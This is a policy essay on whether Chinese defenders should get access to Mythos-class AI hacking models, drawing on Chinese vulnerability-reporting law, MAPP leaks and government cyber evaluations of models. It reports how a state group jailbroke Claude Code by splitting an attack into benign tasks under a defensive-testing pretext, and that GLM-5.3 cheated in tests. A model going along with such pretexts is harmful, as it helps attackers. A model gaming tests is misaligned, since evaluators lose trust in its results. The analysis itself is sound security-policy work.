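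These results make the gap look smaller than it is. Aisle gave its models the relevant code, so they didn't have to do most of the searching, and detecting a flaw is easier than exploiting it. In Anthropic's Firefox comparison, Opus 4.6 was far worse than Mythos Preview at writing working exploits.

The evidence is also hard to apply to China. If cheap open-weight models are nearly as good as Mythos, Chinese defenders can use them today and lose little by being outside Glasswing. Exclusion hurts them more if those models are much worse, but then keeping Mythos away from attackers is also more valuable.

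Joshua Saxe makes a practitioner's version of the case in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. In Saxe's experience, testers hired to break into company networks succeed alarmingly often, so attackers already had plenty of ways in before AI. Defenders lack the time to deal with anything beyond the most obvious risks. Saxe hopes that each human security engineer might eventually have a hundred AI agents to find and repair faults. Developing such systems will take experiments by thousands of company teams, students and hobbyists, who need access to the model to run them. People raised similar fears about encryption in the 1990s and later about Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, but Saxe believes that openness favoured defenders each time.

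Saxe also observed in June 2026 that AI had not produced a surge in successful attacks, but was willing to support restrictions if the evidence changed. AI-assisted attacks then rose in the autumn. The Zero Energy tests also matter here, because a model that can take over a network unaided gives attackers the same cheap labour that Saxe wants for defenders.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) focuses more on cybersecurity funding and control over access to AI. While Washington concentrates on keeping models from bad actors, the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. Restricted releases and export orders also let a few companies and officials decide who may use advanced AI. Stimson still accepts that a temporary restriction may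 have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

R Street, Saxe and Stimson all argue against restricted access in general. None calls for Chinese access, and R Street describes China as an adversary. Their reasoning also applies to a Chinese bank, which can scan its own code just as an American one can. But it shows only that the bank would be safer with the model. An American official who doesn't care about the bank's safety needs another reason to help, such as preventing damage that might spread from China.

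### Who should decide which hospitals are protected?

Fairness is a reason to help that doesn't depend on American interests. A patient in Chengdu has as much to lose from a hospital shutdown as a patient in Cleveland, and neither had any say in Anthropic's choice of partners. On this view, a private American company with its own commercial and political interests should not decide whose hospitals are safe.

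Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, made the complaint sarcastically. In ChinaTalk's translation, the writer imagines Anthropic warning that evil nations will soon have the same abilities, then offering to protect upright companies that share its values. Anthropic would decide whom to protect first based on each company's payment and its "values-alignment score". The writer likens this to collecting protection money. Anthropic actually gave its partners a large amount of free use, though it plans to charge them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once that runs out.

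In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan of the state-affiliated China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations describes an exclusive club that shuts most countries out of advanced AI. Chatham House has a related worry, that most of the world's governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

Most countries are excluded, so the complaint supports wider access for all of them and gives China no special claim. Taking the decision away from Anthropic would help the hospital in Chengdu only if the new decision-maker were more willing to grant access. The most likely replacement is the US government, which has been stricter. Its June export order restricted foreign access even to Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic responded by temporarily withdrawing the model from everyone. An international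 body might allocate access by medical or economic need, but no such body controls a Mythos-class model or can order a company to provide one.

If Anthropic learns of a flaw in equipment that Chinese hospitals use, it arguably has a duty to tell the manufacturer, whoever the patients are. This claim is narrower than the case for access and harder to dismiss, but Anthropic can meet that duty through coordinated disclosure without giving anyone in China the model.

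### Who wants China to have access?

Almost nobody has publicly proposed giving China an unrestricted Mythos-class model, and it is not clear that the think tank representative in Singapore was asking for one.

Graylin opposes technology controls more strongly than most American commentators and regards any lead in hacking ability as temporary. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin wants American labs to release open-source models to China that are comparable to China's own. But the essay would keep export controls for military dangers and other threats, listing "cyber" first, so it does not seem to call for releasing Mythos. In the interview with Lindsay, Graylin also suggested that the world's AI labs work together on one project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. If China took part, its labs would presumably receive the resulting model, but Graylin did not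 say what should happen to the model's hacking abilities.

Other American supporters of cooperation ask for talks. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) names several, including the journalist Sebastian Mallaby and the columnist Thomas Friedman. According to The Wire China, Mallaby argues that controls on AI chips have failed and that the US and China should reach a safety agreement like the Cold War nuclear agreements. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Friedman quotes Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, who wants both countries to control the spread of such models and build defences against them. Robert Wright, in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, favours a treaty and deep economic and scientific engagement, but doesn't propose handing over a model.

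MacCarthy and Schonander came close to endorsing access in July. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), they accept that Chinese institutions might find the latest American models useful for defence, but they would keep access off the agenda of the official talks. They also quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States.

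Prominent Chinese figures mostly want China to build its own model. Li concludes that Mythos makes technological independence more urgent, and calls for multilateral governance of AI. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, likened Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China must develop an equivalent, according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. Zhou's company would probably profit from such an effort, but the risks of depending on a foreign company's model are also a good security reason for self-reliance.

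The clearest proposal for Chinese access is in *Before parity*, an essay China Books Review published before the May summit. It suggests that the United States offer "highly controlled access" to an agreed list of systemically important Chinese firms in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and a cap would limit how much the firms could use the model. The essay assumes that Chinese intelligence is already doing all it can to gain access to Mythos, which helps explain why even this proposal would not let Chinese firms operate the model themselves.

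## Would access given to Chinese defenders reach Chinese state hackers?

Even under the plan in *Before parity*, a Chinese company would receive a report on the flaws in its software and might have to pass that report to the government. Since 2021, Chinese law has required software and hardware makers to tell the government about flaws within two days, and other parts of that government break into American networks.

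### What the 2021 rules require

Three agencies issued the rules in July 2021: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, sets out the duties of each group.

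| Who | What they must do about a flaw | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of hardware and software | Check and repair it, report it to MIIT within two days, tell the supplier of any faulty component, warn customers where they need to act | Ignore reports from outsiders |
| Network operators, such as banks | Check and repair it promptly | Ignore reports from outsiders |
| People and organisations that look for flaws or publish them | Publish protective measures along with the flaw | Publish before the maker has dealt with the flaw, unless the authorities agree; release attack tools; give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker |
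| Everyone else | Nothing, though the rules encourage them to tell the maker and four government databases | Collect, sell or publish flaws unlawfully |

A maker that refuses to comply, or whose failure to do so has serious consequences, can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Researchers also need police approval to publish flaws during major national events.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether a bank has to report too. Duan and Xie list no such duty for network operators, such as banks. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide that treats the rules as current, says that operators must also report to MIIT within two days. This matters because a bank is one of the most likely candidates for access. It could use a model to find and repair a flaw in its payment system without telling anyone if operators have no duty to report.

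Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank on technology and security, observed in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that much of what the rules require is ordinary coordinated disclosure with legal penalties attached. He was most troubled by the requirement to report flaws to MIIT within two days. Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, also warned that a government that gathers unpatched flaws in one place gives foreign spies something very valuable to steal.

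Suppose Huawei's programmers used a Mythos-class model to find a serious flaw in openEuler. They would have to tell MIIT within two days. If the repair then took 32 days, the time openEuler took to issue its advisory on Copy Fail after the upstream fix, the ministry would know about the flaw for a month before openEuler's users could protect themselves. If the faulty code came from Linux, servers in other countries might be open to the same attack. The two-day deadline runs from when the maker learns of the flaw, whatever the source, so a private warning from Anthropic would also start it.

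### From MIIT to the Ministry of State Security

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the reports can reach the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. The MSS did not issue the rules and does not receive the reports directly.

The rules require MIIT to share what it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team. CNCERT/CC also runs its own database and uses it to give partners early warning so they can protect their customers. Those partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau; Beijing Topsec, a Chinese army contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem; and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence.

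Cary and Del Rosso established this route from the text of the rules and from membership lists. They did not trace any individual flaw from a company's report to an attack, and they could not see inside MIIT's platform, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number. They also think the platform probably helps Chinese defenders. A security company that learns of a flaw early can write rules to detect attacks on it before a patch exists.

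The MSS also receives flaws more directly, through its own database, which 151 security companies have agreed to supply. To join the top tier, a company must employ at least 20 people who look for flaws and hand over at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. From these conditions, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the companies employ at least 1,190 such researchers and deliver at least 1,955 flaws a year. According to *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024), a report by the French security company Intrinsec, people who submit flaws to the national database must include code that demonstrates them. Hackers can often turn such code into an exploit with little more work.

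In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that China's Ministry of State Security was delaying publication of serious flaws while its hackers used them. The ministry then removed the historical data from its website. In 2022 Microsoft thought the new reporting rules had probably contributed to Chinese groups using more zero-days, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

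CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but in 2022 it published ten. This change is harder to explain innocently, because if MIIT had been passing reports to the manufacturers, the entries should have appeared once patches came out. One foreign manufacturer that reported its own flaws to MIIT told the researchers that MIIT sent it none in return, and that reports from Chinese researchers had fallen sharply. This is a single company's experience, but it is consistent with the missing entries.

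A large collection of internal chats leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for state agencies, has since shown the system from a contractor's side. The chats include a discussion about asking the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest (Insurance Journal, 2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the logs, called the contest a likely "vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. According to Lawfare, i-Soon's employees believed that provincial security offices passed the contest's exploits to contractors. Their belief is weaker evidence than a record of a transfer, but it carries some weight because receiving exploits was part of their business.

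Cary and Del Rosso found 103 companies on MIIT's membership lists, 48 of which also supply the MSS database. An American developer looking for Chinese partners with the skill to use a Mythos-class model would probably find some of the same companies. A hospital or grid operator has no quota of flaws to deliver, but it may hire one of these companies to protect it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires every Chinese organisation to assist state intelligence work, and a company asked to hand over its account could hardly refuse in public.

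### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

The best-known penalty under this system fell on Alibaba Cloud, which had behaved well by international standards. On 24 November 2021, its engineer Chen Zhaojun reported Log4Shell to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. Chen explained that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a short piece of text. Apache's volunteers began work on a fix. By 9 December the details were public, and attackers worldwide were using them.

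MIIT said it heard of the flaw that day from other security organisations. Later in December, Chinese newspapers reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its threat-sharing platform for six months for failing to report the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had not at first understood how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its compliance.

It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rules. A product's maker must report flaws within two days, but Apache made Log4j, so this duty did not clearly apply to Alibaba. The ban on telling foreigners about flaws also makes an exception for the maker. Alibaba did use Log4j in its own services, which may have been enough for the duty to apply. The ministry may also have expected more from Alibaba, as a partner, than the rules require of everyone. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that researchers must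 report flaws in other companies' code too.

The episode therefore shows how the ministry can enforce more than the written rule requires. It does not show anyone using early notice to mount an attack, because Apache knew about the flaw two weeks before the ministry says it found out. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, investigated in 2022 and found no evidence that China had used advance knowledge of the flaw to break into networks.

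The lesson for access decisions is that the next engineer in Chen's position, knowing what happened to Alibaba Cloud, will probably tell the ministry at the same time as the maintainers, or before them. American policy has discouraged reports too. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) examined disclosure records for several kinds of software and found that reports from some Chinese firms had already dropped after Washington put those firms on a trade blacklist.

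### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has shared information about software flaws with Chinese defenders since 2008 through its Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). It tells security companies in many countries about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the day the patches come out. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program in 2025.

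In May of that year a Vietnamese researcher broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a hacking contest in Berlin, and gave Microsoft the details. An employee of Trend Micro, the company behind the contest, later said that MAPP members received notices about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attacks on 7 July and published its patches on 8 July, but the patches were incomplete and attackers got around them. By late July the Dutch company Eye Security had counted more than 400 victims. The victims of the attacks included the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed two groups that it links to the Chinese state and a third based in China.

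The dates are suspicious because attackers often reconstruct a flaw from its patch, and on 7 July there was no patch to study. Someone could have leaked the warning that members had just received, leaked the contest entry, or found the flaw independently. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to maintain SharePoint. Those engineers are another possible source, although ProPublica had no evidence that they were involved. Microsoft investigated the programme and has published no finding that a member leaked.

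In August 2025 Microsoft told Bloomberg that companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive demonstration code. They would instead get a general written description when the patch came out. The rule depends on the law of a company's country, so Microsoft did not have to prove wrongdoing by any particular company.

The evidence of a leak was stronger in an earlier case. In 2012 attack code for a Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website, and it contained data that Microsoft had sent to MAPP members. Microsoft concluded that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled it. Nobody showed that DPTech had given the data to the state. Microsoft kept other Chinese firms in the programme, presumably because they protect many of its customers. After the SharePoint attacks 13 years later,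 Microsoft reduced what those firms receive but still let them stay.

### What Chinese state hackers already do

In February 2024 American agencies and their allies warned that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The networks held little worth stealing, and the agencies concluded that the group was pre-positioning, or gaining access in advance so it could cause disruption in a crisis such as a war over Taiwan. It was hard to notice because it mostly used the administrative tools already on its victims' computers.

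In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it had detected in September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They divided the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

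The model also made mistakes, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. It relied mostly on common open-source tools and was much weaker than Mythos Preview, which appeared five months later. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own networks, so the account depends largely on Anthropic's own statements.

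More evidence supports the QTFY case of August 2026, including court documents and a joint advisory by the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force (2026), *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*. With a court's permission, the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The Hacker News' *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (2026) reports that the group used its proxy network, which hides where traffic comes from, to profile American organisations and steal their data.

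According to the Justice Department's account in MeriTalk, QTFY works through a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, and sells hacking services to both the MSS and the army. GovTech Review's *US DoJ and FBI seize Chinese hacking platforms* (2026) lists NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, the Justice Department, power companies and hospitals among the targets of "break-ins and attempts", a phrase that doesn't specify which of them the group entered. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, expects Beijing to keep using such botnets because they are useful. The Justice Department had already broken up an earlier one made up of more than 200,000 consumer devices.

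Nanjing Xinjiuwei was a private firm whose customers were China's intelligence service and army. Companies like it complicate any proposal to give access to private firms and withhold it from the state.

### Beijing's denials and America's own secret flaws

China denies sponsoring any of this. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued in a series of reports in 2024 that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon to win larger budgets. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December had made indirect remarks linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took these as an admission.

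Beijing also accuses the United States of hacking. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the MSS said that the NSA had used 42 hacking tools against the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time for its banks, power grid and other users. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny it. In September 2026 the head of the MSS, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

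The NSA presumably spies on China, and it certainly keeps flaws secret. The self-spreading program that disrupted English hospitals in 2017 was built around an NSA exploit for Windows. The agency had used the flaw for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of its tools. Critics of the Chinese rules therefore have to explain why those rules are worse than what the NSA does.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. An agency that finds or buys an unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other members within one working day. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. Agencies that disagree then have seven more working days to try to reach agreement. A board makes the decision,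 by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security as well as the intelligence agencies.

The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how valuable it is for spying. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven working days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision each year.

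This process has large gaps. The charter exempts some flaws that the government obtains under confidentiality agreements or from foreign partners, and the board meets in secret. In its first public count, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it disclosed.

The clearest difference from China's rules is that the American process covers flaws that government agencies already hold, and an American company that finds a flaw in its own product has no general duty to tell the NSA. Some do so voluntarily. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that Microsoft gave intelligence agencies information about flaws before it released fixes. The NSA has also reportedly used Mythos, which gives a Chinese bank another reason to hesitate before sending its code to an American developer.

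This counterargument refutes the claim that only China turns defenders' discoveries into weapons, but it gives less support to the case for access. American officials have to judge whether a Chinese recipient would strengthen the people who attack American networks, and the answer doesn't change because the NSA does similar things to China. The comparison matters more in a negotiation, where both sides would have to accept limits on something they both do.

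### How much would access add?

China's hackers are effective without Mythos. *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026) reports that they were exploiting a critical flaw called React2Shell within a day. In the autumn of 2026 they combined a set of PHP flaws called PHP2Shell with another flaw to take full control of firewalls, including two at an organisation affiliated with the US government, according to *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026). They also used a zero-day in VMware's server software to hide their tracks, according to *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (Zorz, 2026).

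Chinese state hackers often don't need new flaws. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* says that QTFY targeted more than 300 organisations, and lists five flaws it exploited in corporate remote-access and file-transfer products. All five are in the public catalogue, though QTFY may have used some of them before they were listed. A group that can enter through an unpatched gateway gains little from a model that finds zero-days. It would gain more from one that can run the rest of the intrusion, as the two OpenAI models did on the Zero Energy network.

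Access could give Chinese state hackers many more zero-days. The minimum quota for the MSS's 1,190 researchers works out to fewer than two flaws each per year. Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May 2026. The figures aren't fully comparable, since companies may exceed the quota and Anthropic's count includes unverified reports, but the gap is probably too large for these differences to explain.

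DeSombre Bernsen said on Lawfare's podcast that finding flaws is highly manual work, in which China benefits from having more people. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* argues that China's best flaw discoveries come from a fairly small group of elite civilian hackers. If the second account is right, a Mythos-class model would ease a shortage, because an ordinary contractor could do some of what only that group can do now. If China already has plenty of skilled people, the model would add less, because it would save labour that isn't scarce.

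The benefit to state hackers also depends on what the recipient gets. Unrestricted remote access would give them nearly everything, if they could reach the account. Safeguards and monitoring would help less than they seem to, because the cover story hackers used in 2025 would now be true. If a Chinese security company asked for an exploit to test a customer's network, Anthropic could not tell whether it sent the result to the customer, to the MSS or to both.

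A scan by the developer reveals much less. If it covers only code that a Chinese bank wrote for itself, the MSS learns how to break into a Chinese bank, which doesn't harm the United States. Cary and Del Rosso note that the police ministry hacks targets inside China, so a report on flaws in Chinese phones and apps could help it watch dissidents or Uyghurs. Flaws in shared code such as Linux would be useful against American servers until those servers were patched.

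Chinese defenders would have to use the same findings faster than the hackers do, and the evidence on whether they can is discouraging. In August 2026 researchers at a Californian company used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Attacks began before the fix was public. A week after disclosure, American operators had fixed more than a quarter of their vulnerable services, while Chinese operators had fixed 4%, according to figures in an essay by Chang Che for ChinaTalk, summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Che concludes that China has become good at collecting flaws but is still poor at fixing them. One week of data on one flaw is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the delays with Copy Fail and OpenSSH also support it.

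Chinese companies are building their own tools. By April 2026, Zhou Hongyi's company 360 said an AI agent had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, some of them in Microsoft Office, according to Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). It later claimed that a newer system had found 3,432, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, and Zhou acknowledged a gap of 20 to 30% with American models, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*. Any benefit state hackers got from an American model would be greatest now, while that gap is open.

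## How long can refusal keep these abilities from China?

Chinese companies can build such models themselves, so refusing them American ones only delays when they get the same abilities. This delay, or lead time, runs from the first American model with a given ability to the first Chinese model that matches it. In the spring of 2026, a former American official estimated it at about seven months. By December, a British government institute had found that a Chinese model, available for anyone to download, attacked simulated company networks about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June.

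### The argument for buying time

In *China's own Mythos is coming*, an article on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site, Chris McGuire argued that a defender who gets the stronger model first can find and repair flaws before an attacker with an equal model starts looking. McGuire, who worked on technology at the US National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, therefore wanted the United States to use its seven-month lead to secure its entire digital infrastructure. This work would be continuous, because each new model can be used to find more flaws.

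McGuire believes Washington could stretch the lead to 18 months or more, because Chinese developers depend on American and allied technology. They train their models on American chips and on the answers of American models (distillation), and Chinese chipmakers need machines that only the United States, the Netherlands and Japan can supply. McGuire would stop all exports to China of AI chips and the equipment for making advanced ones. McGuire would also require licences for large chip orders anywhere in the world, to make smuggling harder, and block Chinese companies from using American chips and models over the internet.

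Refusing Mythos to a Chinese bank is a small part of this programme. It keeps China from having the ability on the first day, but the length of the delay depends on how quickly Chinese developers work and how many chips they have. McGuire gives no calculation for the 18 months, so the figure is best read as an informed guess about what a full set of controls might achieve.

The seven-month estimate was close to what others expected. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July, the host cites two forecasts of a Chinese model on Mythos's level. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, promised one before the end of the year, and the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027.

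### What government testers have found

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test Chinese models on hacking. They estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by finding the American model whose scores a new Chinese model matches and counting the months between the two releases.

Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. But Opus 4.6 came before Anthropic's large jump in April. CAISI also used ExploitBench, which measures how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

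The lag was about the same on short hacking tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in a long attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. Both lags were shorter than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

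Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 also broke instructions in separate tests, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Testers have to check for such shortcuts, or they will credit a model with skills it doesn't have.

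A bigger change came with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 24 October. Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first network, Doing Life, as an imitation of a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker ways of logging in turned off. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Kimi finished in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10.

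In a harder version, the model starts outside, with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack. Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never got past step 21. A successful Kimi attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, so the testers did not have to trick it or remove safeguards.

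Ten attempts per model are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%, so Mythos 5 might be clearly better or clearly worse than Kimi. On the first network, Kimi reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19, which makes a very large difference less likely. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks, and both versions of Doing Life contained a planted path for the attacker.

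Even so, McGuire's estimate has held up well. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared six and a half months after Mythos Preview and four and a half months after Mythos 5. For attacks on networks with only basic protection, the period McGuire wanted to use is over. The lead has also not grown towards 18 months.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, the company's July model, with much more training on top. Moonshot thus made a large advance in three months without building a new model from scratch. The extra training needed chips, so a shortage would have slowed it, but chip controls that begin now can't take back the chips Moonshot already has.

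### Why finding, exploiting and breaching give different gaps

Chinese models are closer to American ones at some parts of hacking than at others, so no single number describes the American lead. The largest differences appeared in July, when the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, and in December on Zero Energy, the network that OpenAI's newest models took over.

| Ability | Chinese result | American result | Tester |
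|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 3,432 claimed by the company 360, with 105 confirmed | No comparable test | 360, June |
| Exploiting known Chrome flaws | Kimi K3 gained full control with 0 of 41 | Best models averaged 20 of 41 | CAISI (2026) with AISI, July |
| Attacking a weakly defended network | Kimi K3 averaged step 17 of 32 | Best models averaged step 28.5 | CAISI with AISI, July |
| Attacking a network with basic protection | Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5 succeeded in 2 of 10 | AISI, December |
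| Attacking a well-secured network | Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 | AISI, December |

Finding flaws is the easiest of these abilities for a weaker model, because it can search the same code many times and a wrong guess wastes only the time needed to check it. Zhou Hongyi's company, 360, relies on this. When it unveiled its flaw-finding system, Tulongfeng, in June, Zhou argued that 360 could make up for weaker Chinese models by combining them with expert knowledge, databases of earlier flaws and automated tools, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

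Chinese authorities had confirmed only 3% of the flaws that 360 claimed, and Reuters could not check any of the figures. The other 97% may be waiting for review rather than wrong. But the totals don't show how serious the flaws are or whether Tulongfeng could turn any of them into a working attack, so they don't support Zhou's claim that it has "Mythos-equivalent capabilities".

A report of 30 November is better evidence of how well Chinese models find mistakes. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China collected weaknesses in 119 proposals for new Chinese encryption standards. They credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). A Z.ai model helped find 56 of the 63.

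The proposals are experimental and hardly anyone uses them yet, whereas the weaknesses that American companies announced in December affect cryptography already in use. China had published the proposals in September so that researchers could attack them, and new designs usually contain more mistakes than code that people have examined for 20 years. The 63 were also a small part of the 556 findings the researchers compiled. The report shows that Chinese models are useful for this work, but without a test of American models on the same proposals, it doesn't show how far behind the Chinese models are.

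Exploiting a flaw is harder, because the model has to get past the computer's protections and control exactly what happens in memory. An attack that almost works may only cause a crash. In July, Kimi K3 made progress on many of the Chrome flaws and scored 32% overall, but it never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code.

Moonshot's own figures suggest that this gap has since narrowed. The company tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, giving the model the source code and a short hint. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the released version built a working attack for 81.0% of the flaws within three attempts. No outsider has confirmed the result, and AISI's December tests did not cover exploit development. The flaws were also already known, and no independent test has yet shown a Chinese model finding and exploiting unknown flaws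 in major software largely unaided, as Mythos Preview did in April.

Breaching a network requires many successes in a row. Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, told ChinaTalk that AI was good at finding bugs even before Mythos, and that the newest models added the ability to carry out projects of 10, 20 or 50 steps over hours or weeks. A small difference in the success rate at each step becomes a large one over the whole attack. If one model succeeds at each step 99% of the time and another 95% of the time, the first completes a 32-step attack 72% of the time (0.99³²) and the second 19% of the time (0.95³²). Real models can go back and try again, so this calculation exaggerates the difference.

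A lead in breaching networks can disappear quickly, because a breach takes many steps and a modest improvement at each one greatly raises the chance of completing them all. The lead in taking over well-secured networks still existed in December. According to Martin, Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Published comparisons understate the American lead when companies hold back their strongest models. CAISI estimated in the spring that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but it compared publicly released models. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese company matches it in October, the American lead would appear to be three months when it was actually nine.

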